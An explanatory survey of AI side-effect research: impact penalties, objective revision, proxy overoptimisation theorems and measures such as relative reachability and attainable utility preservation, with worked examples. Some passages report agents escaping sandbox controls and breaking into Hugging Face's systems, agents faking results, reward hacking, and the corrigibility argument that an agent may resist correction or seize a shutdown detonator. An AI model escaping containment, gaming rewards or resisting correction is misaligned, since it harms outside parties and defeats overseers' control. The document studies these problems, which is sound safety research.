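# Impact measures for AI agents combined with objectives that humans revise

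## Why agents with incomplete objectives cause side effects

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to score well on an objective, usually a formula that its designers wrote. Designers rarely include everything they care about in the formula, so the agent can do its task while damaging something the formula leaves out. A side effect is a change that the agent causes but the objective neither requires nor measures. Researchers often pair two remedies. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score for changing the world more than the task needs. Revision means people replace or correct the objective while the agent is in use.

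*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot assistant in a factory. Its designers specify the objective wrongly, and the robot breaks expensive equipment. They correct the objective straight away and the robot's behaviour improves, but the equipment stays broken. The factory could have used that equipment to make several kinds of product, so the loss also affects jobs unrelated to the original mistake.

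### States, rewards and Q-values

Formal work on side effects uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the basic terms in a chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *agent* is the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* is everything outside it. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the boxes are and whether the machine works. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state.

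Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a factory hall. It can go straight, which takes two steps and wrecks a machine on the first, or it can take a four-step detour that touches nothing. It receives a reward of 1 when the box arrives and 0 at every other step.

Most objectives *discount* later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step counts for 0.9, and one on the fourth for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. *RL Basics*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the rule of thumb that an agent effectively looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is about 10 steps for this robot and about 100 for an agent with γ = 0.99.

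The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Going straight has a Q-value of 0.9, and the detour has a Q-value of 0.729. The *value* of a state is the Q-value of the best action there, so the starting state has a value of 0.9. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the robot goes straight through the machine.

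This calculation does not include the machine's condition. The robot has no aim of breaking the machine, but it gains nothing by keeping it intact and gains a little by saving two steps. The robot goes straight even when the advantage is very small. With γ = 0.996, the default setting in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the Q-values are 0.996 for going straight and 0.988 for the longer route.

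An agent seldom knows its Q-values at the start, so in Q-learning, a common method that Turner and colleagues also use, it begins with guesses. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to its discounted guess for the best action now available, then moves its guess for the previous action part of the way towards that sum. With enough varied trials, the guesses end up close to the correct values.

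Suppose the designers now correct the objective to give a reward of 1 for each part the machine stamps out, at one part per step. If the machine still works, an agent that keeps it running can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the machine is wrecked, every action has a Q-value of 0 under the corrected objective, and no policy can recover the difference. The new objective is right, but the agent can no longer achieve it. Turner and colleagues call correction "futile" in such a case.

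### Why designers cannot list everything

A designer who thinks of the machine in advance can easily fix this by subtracting 5 for breaking it. The straight route then scores −4.1, so the robot takes the detour. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discuss this fix with a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. A penalty for breaking the vase protects it, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption.

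The list also gets longer as the agent gets more capable. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to filter spam from one account. A weak system would sort messages, but a very powerful one could also satisfy the goal by shutting down the whole internet. Designers can add a clause against killing anyone, then one against imprisoning people, then one against reducing their happiness or free will, but each increase in power makes further clauses necessary. Turner and colleagues mention that designers also leave gaps because they run short of time, make mistakes, or do not know which of two outcomes is better.

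The *true utility* is a function that scores states of the world by how good they are for the people concerned. The *proxy objective* is what the agent pursues, and it leaves out part of the true utility. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) compare the designer to King Midas, whose wish for gold left out his need for food, and model mathematically when pursuing a fixed proxy lowers true utility overall.

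Amodei and colleagues argue only that side effects are bad on average, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, and an arbitrary change is more likely to make a good arrangement worse than better. They add that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. A blanket penalty on change will therefore sometimes block an improvement, and its defenders have to count this as a drawback.

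Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which the agent uses a trick to satisfy its objective as literally written. A cleaning robot hacks its reward if it switches off its own vision so that it finds no messes. Breaking a vase while actually cleaning is a side effect.

Reward hacking and side effects can happen in the same episode. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during internal cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary driver, since the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks, but the harm fell on an outside company whose systems were not part of those tasks.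 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What each remedy does and what it lacks

An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward in proportion to an *impact measure*, a formula for how much an action changes the world or what anyone can still achieve in it. Designers therefore don't need to list every fragile thing. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for wrecking the machine and zero for the detour. The straight route then scores 0.7 instead of 0.9, which is less than the detour's 0.729, so the robot takes the detour and leaves the machine intact. This works even though the designers may never have thought about the machine,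 because the measure only has to register that something large changed. Finding a formula that does this reliably is hard.

The impact penalty contains no information about what people want. An agent with only the penalty and no task would do best by standing still, so someone has to supply a goal. If the designers enter the wrong destination for the box, a robot with an impact penalty will keep carrying it carefully to the wrong place, so someone also has to correct the goal when it turns out to be wrong.

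Turner and colleagues treat writing an objective as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out a policy and follows it, and the designers watch the results and correct the function for the next round. They judge the agent by its total *regret*, the reward it missed over all rounds as measured by the correct function, which nobody has written down yet in the early rounds. A box in the wrong place adds little regret because the designers can fix the destination before the next round, whereas a wrecked machine reduces the reward in every round that follows.

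Revising the objective can correct mistakes that people can see and undo, but it comes too late for irreversible ones. The penalty is meant to prevent those, so it has to work before anyone knows what the mistake is. Turner and colleagues argue for combining the two because irreversible damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, spoils every plan that involves a clean floor. An agent that avoids such damage will probably also keep the correct goal achievable, even while that goal is unknown.

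That argument assumes that people can still make the correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility* why this assumption may fail. Suppose an agent maximises some function U and its programmers want to replace U with a better function. The agent evaluates the replacement using U, so a future in which it stops pursuing U looks bad. It therefore has an incentive to prevent the change, even if it understands that its programmers never meant to give it U. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction and does not manipulate or deceive the people who attempt it. The incentive matters little while programmers can simply switch the agent off and rewrite it, but it becomes a problem once the agent is capable enough to interfere with them.

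### Where the ideas came from

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on both remedies early. His paper *Utility indifference* (2010) describes a person with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against its makers. An AI that knew this would have a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed adjusting the function the AI uses to score outcomes so that it would expect the same score whether or not the explosion happened, and would therefore gain nothing by interfering.

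In early 2012, Armstrong turned to limiting AI's impact. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), he asked readers to help define a number that would measure how different the world would be if a given AI had never existed. He wanted one because reduced impact "gives us time to correct errors", a reason that already linked limiting an AI's impact to letting humans revise its objective.

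In a follow-up a year later, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong (2013) showed how such a penalty should affect an AI's choice of action. The AI in the example earns a utility of 1 if at least one paperclip is built, and nothing more for extra paperclips. Doing nothing earns 0 and incurs no penalty. Building a paperclip or two earns close to 1 and incurs almost no penalty. Taking over the universe to make the paperclip more certain earns slightly more but, if the measure works, incurs a large penalty. The AI should therefore prefer to build a paperclip or two. The setup was deliberately unrealistic, with a bomb that destroys the box, the AI and the paperclip after an hour, and Armstrong left open how anyone would get useful work out of such a system.

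The two lines of work were in tension at first, although Armstrong was an author of both 2015 papers. He and Levinstein developed the impact penalty as an alternative to spelling out every safety condition. Soares and colleagues doubted that explicit penalties for deceiving or manipulating programmers could make an agent corrigible, because they expected an agent with a motive to deceive to search for methods that the definition of "deception" had missed. An impact penalty works differently, but it also depends on a formula that covers the harmful cases.

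In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the discussion from superintelligent machines to ordinary engineering. Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as a problem researchers could begin to study with the reinforcement learning systems they already had. They listed several approaches, including penalising change. Another was to leave the agent uncertain about its reward function and have it assume that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

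Turner and colleagues combined these ideas three years later in a penalty whose stated purpose was to keep later corrections worth making. Turner (2022) then covered both limited impact and resistance to correction in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and proved that for most reward functions the best policy avoids being switched off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had meanwhile studied incomplete objectives, and presented their results as theoretical support for both impact avoidance and interactive revision.

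## What a fixed, incomplete objective costs

An incomplete objective does not always cause harm, because an agent might improve the things the objective includes and leave everything else alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when harm is certain, using a model in which everything people care about competes for the same limited resources.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L. Each number measures one *attribute*, an aspect of the world that the human cares about. The true utility U gives each state a single score that rises whenever any attribute rises. The function C measures how much of the available resources a state uses. It also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Once C(s) reaches 0, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.

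The human cannot describe all L attributes to the agent, so they pick a smaller number, J, and write a proxy objective that depends only on those. The remaining attributes are *unmentioned*. The agent then changes the world step by step, and the proxy either rises as high as it can go or keeps rising without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent does this, so their results hold for any optimisation method. In this part of the paper, the human never changes the proxy.

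Their example is a system that recommends content to users and has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only the first two attributes in the proxy.

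Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. U is 16, and the squares add up to exactly 100, so no attribute can rise unless another falls.

### Where the optimisation ends

Theorem 1 says that if the agent's changes settle to a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state. If diversity were still above 0, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on ad revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the agent would not have finished optimising.

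In the example, the agent ends near (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where U is about 14.1. This is lower than at the start, but U may rise before it falls. If the agent shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, it passes through (5, 5, 5, 5), where U reaches its maximum of 20. Continuing past that point is *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy still rises while true utility falls.

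Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with an attribute's *sensitivity*, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute in the current state. Here each attribute adds to U one for one and uses resources at a rate of 2sᵢ, so its sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). Another unit of resource therefore adds less utility the more of the attribute there already is.

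| State | Proxy | True utility | Sensitivity of the two proxy attributes | Sensitivity of the two unmentioned attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0.07 | grows without limit |

At the start, a unit of resource does seven times as much good in revenue or engagement as in diversity or well-being, so moving resources to the first two helps. At (5, 5, 5, 5), a unit does equal good in all four, and every further transfer does more harm than good. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and takes 2 from the unmentioned attributes.

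The early rise is not guaranteed. An agent could let diversity and well-being drop to 0 before it raises anything else, in which case U would first fall to 2.

The final state can be better than the first. A badly run system at (1, 1, 1, 1) has a utility of 4 and leaves most of its resources unused, so optimising the same proxy raises its utility to 14.1. A proxy with three of the four attributes would end with U at about 17.3, which is higher than 16. Theorem 1 gives the state where optimisation ends, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this state "may not even be suboptimal".

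### When the losses have no limit

The loss in the recommender example is small because the unmentioned attributes cannot fall below 0. Theorem 2 covers attributes that can get much worse.

Its condition is that for any utility level u, however low, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is *compact*, which here means that it has a finite extent and includes its edges. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

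If the condition holds, no incomplete proxy is safe once the floors are low enough. For every utility level u, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes, and every attribute the proxy omits, optimisation is *u-costly* if that omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This means that if the proxy approaches its highest possible value and stays near it, true utility ends at u or lower. If the proxy only keeps returning near that value, true utility keeps falling back to u or lower.

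The proof picks the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states with a true utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. If the floor is low enough, the agent can raise the proxy score further by taking a little from an unmentioned attribute in that state and giving it to a proxy attribute. No state with a true utility of at least u has a score that high, so an agent that reaches the higher score must have a true utility below u.

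The theorem also holds in reverse. If the collection is not compact for some u, an agent can keep changing the world forever while utility stays at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that rewards such changes. The agent can raise this proxy as far as it will go while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

A two-attribute example shows how fast the losses can grow. Let U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. The best state is (0, 0), where U is −2. Optimizing a proxy that counts only s₁ pushes s₂ down to its floor and s₁ up by the same amount.

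| Floor for s₂ | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, −1) | −3.1 |
| −5 | (5, −5) | −148.4 |
| −10 | (10, −10) | −22,026 |

The gain from s₁ can never exceed 1, because −e^(−s₁) only rises from −1 towards 0. The loss from s₂ is finite for any particular floor on s₂, but it grows without limit as that floor is lowered. The damage a fixed proxy can do therefore depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall.

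Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their recommender example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it does so only in part. The model requires C to rise with every attribute, and the example's C is a sum of squares, which rises with an attribute only when that attribute is above 0. Below 0, the square grows as the attribute falls, so making diversity negative would use up resources instead of freeing them. The agent therefore still stops at 14.1 when the floors are lowered.

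Compactness is hard to check directly, so Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee it:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to 0.
- U and C are both *additively separable*, so each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- Each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of resources, η.

As the world moves ever further in one direction, the attributes cannot all rise, because resources would run out, so at least one has to fall. The rising attributes yield less and less utility per unit of resource, while the falling ones never become less valuable. Eventually, moving a unit of resource loses more utility than it gains, by at least a fixed margin. The third condition ensures that moving further always shifts a meaningful amount of resources, so the losses add up without limit. The two-attribute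 example meets all three conditions, with a sensitivity of e^(−sᵢ) and a cost of exactly 1 per unit.

### How much the assumptions contribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper was reviewed for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2020. One reviewer thought the proofs were correct but that the results followed mostly from the assumptions, especially the assumption that U, C and the proxy increase with every attribute. This reviewer paraphrased Theorem 1 as the claim that an agent will move as far as possible in a direction if doing so always makes more utility available elsewhere. A second reviewer found it obvious that an objective covering only some attributes could lead to large losses, and called the assumption about U unjustified.

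Theorems 1 and 2 apply only to proxies for which more is always better. Suppose the recommender's proxy instead counted revenue and engagement only up to 5 each. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the agent could not raise its score further, so it would have no incentive to reduce the other two attributes. It would also have no incentive to preserve them, because it would score just as well at (5, 5, 0, 0).

The first reviewer also called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption". It excludes cases where the value of one attribute depends on another, as the value of wealth can depend on having the health to enjoy it. However, only Proposition 1 relies on this assumption, both in the published paper and in the June 2020 supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*. Theorem 2 requires compactness, regardless of how it arises.

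The reviewer suggested making U linear and the set of possible states convex, meaning that a straight line between any two possible states stays within the set. They wondered whether the separable results are only stretched versions of the linear case, but guessed that this was not quite true. Under Proposition 1's conditions, though, the results do reduce to a linear U and a convex C. If each attribute is measured by the utility it contributes, U is a plain sum and the slope of C along each attribute is 1 divided by that attribute's sensitivity. Since sensitivity never rises, this slope never falls, which makes C convex. In the two-attribute example, writing r₁ for −e^(−s₁) and r₂ for −e^(−s₂) turns U into r₁ + r₂ and the constraint into r₁ × r₂ ≥ 1, with both numbers negative. A proxy that pushes r₁ towards 0 therefore forces r₂ towards minus infinity.

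If the constraint is linear as well, the guarantee no longer holds. Take U = s₁ + 2s₂ with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. An agent that optimises only s₁ and can push s₂ down to −d ends with a utility of −d. An agent that optimises only s₂ and can push s₁ down to −d ends with +d, so this incomplete proxy yields more utility the lower s₁ can go. Whether omission hurts then depends on which attribute is missing. Theorem 2's result holds for every incomplete proxy only because the trade-offs are nonlinear, so that increasing an attribute becomes a worse use of resources the more of it there is.

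The reviewer raised their score after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to use the simpler version, although the published theorems still use a general U. The simpler version would have been easier to read and would have lost little under Proposition 1's conditions.

In 2020, another reviewer rejected the set-up itself because it presupposes an agent that can do almost anything, whereas engineers build systems for narrow tasks and test their objectives. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers with a single total could represent what people want across broad tasks, where some options may not be comparable. The first objection has less force for agents with a wide range of actions, but the second still applies because every result here depends on there being one true U.

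### When overoptimisation is mild and when it is severe

In Theorem 2, the gap between proxy and true utility comes from missing attributes. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) instead model the measure as the true goal plus a random error. They select the options with the highest measured scores and check how good those options really are.

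The result depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, large ones are so rare that selecting harder keeps helping for a very long time. If they follow an exponential distribution and the goal has an upper limit, the benefit levels off, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, and the true value of the selected options rises and then drops back to that of an option chosen at random. The highest scores then come mostly from huge errors, and options of low true value need larger errors to reach those scores.

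For the power-law case, the paper derives a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. For normal errors, the paper's formula gives a limit of about one option in fifty billion at a correlation of 0.99. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows something about the extreme errors.

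Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) aims to avoid this assumption, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang also drop it in one theorem. If the largest errors are most common among the worst options, the expected true value can fall without limit, as in Theorem 2.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger of optimizing an imperfect measure of a goal with a simulated recommender. Its users gradually come to prefer whatever they have been shown, and the measure underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive but not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

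Including every attribute in the proxy does not remove the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but weight them differently from the human. In the content recommender, suppose the proxy weights ad revenue ten times as heavily as each of the other three attributes. The agent ends near (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), where U is about 12.8, lower than the 14.1 it reached with two attributes missing.

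Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. One of these is the state with the lowest true utility, which in the recommender is a state such as (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. Including every attribute does keep the agent from wasting resources, so it cannot end at (0, 0, 0, 0). The result shows only that such proxies exist and, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, does not indicate how likely training is to produce one.

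None of this establishes how large a loss must be to count as a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that the papers by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by El-Mhamdi and Hoang both compare results with no optimisation, a standard by which a broken vase and a ruined city are both losses. They add a second reference point, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, and measure how far the agent's result has fallen from the no-optimisation value towards it. If a recommender with all attributes at 0 stands in for that unrelated world, the fall from 16 to 14.1 covers about 12% of the distance, which is harmful but hardly catastrophic.

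*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. It derives a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants that such an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. This minimum grows with the product of two factors: the difficulty of identifying one safe outcome, and roughly the number of alternatives needed in case the first ones are unreachable. For an agent that maintains a power grid's software, the paper suggests the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

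That estimate depends on the main theorem's strong assumption that learning one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but learning about one group still gives no information about another. People and trained models generalise far more than either theorem allows, so the figure is better read as a warning about listing outcomes one by one than as a measurement.

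More hopefully, Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a proxy with very little information about the designer's wishes can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. They model gentle optimisation as a penalty for departing from a default behaviour that uses no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. The only condition is that some of the best default behaviours sometimes turn out better than others.

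The content recommender has the same pattern, with utility rising from 16 to 20 before it falls. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy climbs steadily from 2 to 14.14 and nothing in it changes at 10, where true utility peaks.

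## How an impact penalty is computed

An impact penalty adds a cost that the proxy lacks. At every step, the agent receives

task reward − λ × d(current state; baseline state)

The formula compares the current state with a *baseline* state. The *deviation measure* d turns the difference into a number, and λ sets how heavily that number counts relative to the task reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues separated these choices in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) because a mistake in each causes a different kind of bad behaviour.

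They prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions. An agent under such a ban could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, the reward for making an omelette can exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few steps by walking through a vase isn't worth the penalty for breaking it.

### The baseline

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world changes on its own. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose moving hands would count as impact.

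Krakovna and colleagues show what this can lead to in a *gridworld*, a simulated grid in which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to walk to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the starting state and every other state that contains the dish can no longer be reached. A penalty that counts possibilities lost relative to the start increases when this happens, even though the agent didn't cause it. The agent avoids this increase by taking the sushi off the belt, a behavior called *interference*.

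The *inaction* baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for letting them eat it.

The weakness of this baseline shows in a different example, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the inaction baseline the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every step after the rescue. Suppose the reward for the rescue is 50 and the penalty for each step with an intact vase is 2. With 15 steps left, an agent that leaves the vase alone after the rescue ends with a total of 20. An agent that puts it back on the belt, where it breaks three steps later, is penalized for only those three steps and ends with 44. Krakovna and colleagues use the term *offsetting* for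 this behavior, in which the agent collects its reward and then undoes the benefit of its own task.

Turner and colleagues proposed the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. It compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing on that step, given everything the agent had already done. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward. After that, leaving the vase on the floor is the same as doing nothing and brings no penalty, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

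Some effects take more than one step to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, nothing the agent does on that last step could save it. Comparing the results of single steps therefore misses the damage. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for a while, and compares this with doing nothing all along. The vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

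Rollouts can fail to give an agent a reason to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that leaves a house to go to a shop. It has to open the door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. A measure that counts every change would even penalize the agent for saving the vase. With the inaction baseline, in which nobody ever opened the door, the agent has a reason to close it.

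The baseline that makes an agent close the door also makes it put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent reverses an effect of its own action, but the task required rescuing the vase and didn't require leaving the door open. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to distinguish such cases. If the agent earns reward for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for picking it up, it loses reward by breaking the vase. Designers then have to specify what the task should achieve, which is at least easier than specifying everything the agent should not damage.

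All of these baselines except the starting state depend on what "doing nothing" means. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes within seconds. Any coffee in the car would spill in the crash anyway, so the agent would incur no stepwise penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

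### A world in which the AI was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein use the strictest form of inaction, a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. They imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Because both can happen, the AI can estimate how likely any future is in each case. It then maximises

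U = u − μR

where u is its task, R is the penalty and μ does the job of λ. The task utility u has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so the AI cannot justify a huge impact by a huge gain.

On the scale of atoms, every action changes the whole future. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a long list of measurable variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think that a superintelligent AI would call for millions or billions of them. If V_w is the full list of values in world w, one version of the penalty is

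R = the maximum over w of |P(V_w given X) − P(V_w given ¬X)|

Suppose the list held only one variable, whether the Shanghai market closes up or down. If the chance of a rise is 50% without the AI and 53% with it, R is 0.03.

Using probabilities to measure impact excludes accidental effects. In one example, an AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of them, and Alice wins by that vote. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted which candidate the breakfast would help, so serving it hardly changes either candidate's probability of winning.

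This formula misses some very large changes. Suppose the world would end up in one of a thousand equally likely combinations of values without the AI, and in one of a thousand completely different ones with it. The probability of each combination changes by only 0.001, so R is only 0.001. Adding the differences instead of taking the largest would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and in this case they would work much better.

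They also suggest collecting a large set of utility functions, ideally covering everything people may care about, and checking how much the expected value of each depends on whether the AI was turned on. This is close to AUP, but Armstrong and Levinstein would measure how well the world turns out by those functions, whereas AUP measures how well the agent *could* pursue them if someone asked it to.

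### Which states the agent can still reach

Forecasting billions of variables is out of reach for a small learning agent. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure needs only the number of steps between states. The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

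The simplest deviation measure built on this is *unreachability*, 1 − R(current state; baseline state). It equals 1 as soon as the agent cannot get back to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Once an agent has taken an irreversible step that its task requires, further damage does not increase the penalty.

*Relative reachability* counts how many states the agent has lost, and how far:

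d = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In this example, a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1, so only permanent losses count. If pushing a box to the right makes two states unreachable and pushing it into a corner makes six unreachable, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.6. If the baseline is among the lost states in both cases, unreachability is 1 for both. Because the formula takes the maximum with 0, losing states increases the agent's penalty, but gaining states doesn't change it.

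Relative reachability gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people care about some states much more than others and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. The exact version requires computing reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything larger than a gridworld.

### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the list of states with a set of *auxiliary reward functions*. These are other goals the agent could pursue, and the penalty is the change in how well it could pursue them. For each auxiliary function i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the Q-value of action a under that function. Turner and colleagues define

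PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

SCALE(s) = the sum over i of Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

Dividing by SCALE matters because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Without this division, multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 would make the penalty 100 times larger, even though the agent's abilities would be the same. This version of SCALE requires positive auxiliary rewards. Designers can instead divide by the penalty of some mild action.

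The example of the robot in the factory hall illustrates the calculation. As before, the two-step route wrecks the machine on the first step, the detour takes four steps, γ is 0.9 and delivery gives a reward of 1. We also assume that the robot can keep acting after the delivery. One auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the machine works. The other gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends on its charging pad, which is one square behind the start.

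If the robot does nothing on the first step, the machine keeps running, and the machine's auxiliary value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The robot can reach the pad one step later, so the pad's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. SCALE is the sum of the two, 19. Both routes take the robot one square further from the pad, which lowers the pad's value to 8.1.

| First action | Machine value | Pad value | PENALTY | PENALTY ÷ SCALE |
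|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 8.1 | 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 | 0.574 |
| Start of the detour | 10 | 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.047 |

Later steps also add small penalties, because each changes the robot's distance from the pad. The discounted sum of the scaled penalties over the whole route is 0.664 for going straight and 0.154 for the detour. The robot's total score is the discounted delivery reward minus λ times that sum.

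| λ | Straight | Detour | Doing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0 | Straight |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0 | Straight |
| 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0 | Detour |
| 5 | −2.42 | −0.04 | 0 | Doing nothing |

The robot switches to the detour at a λ of about 0.34 and stops working altogether at about 4.7.

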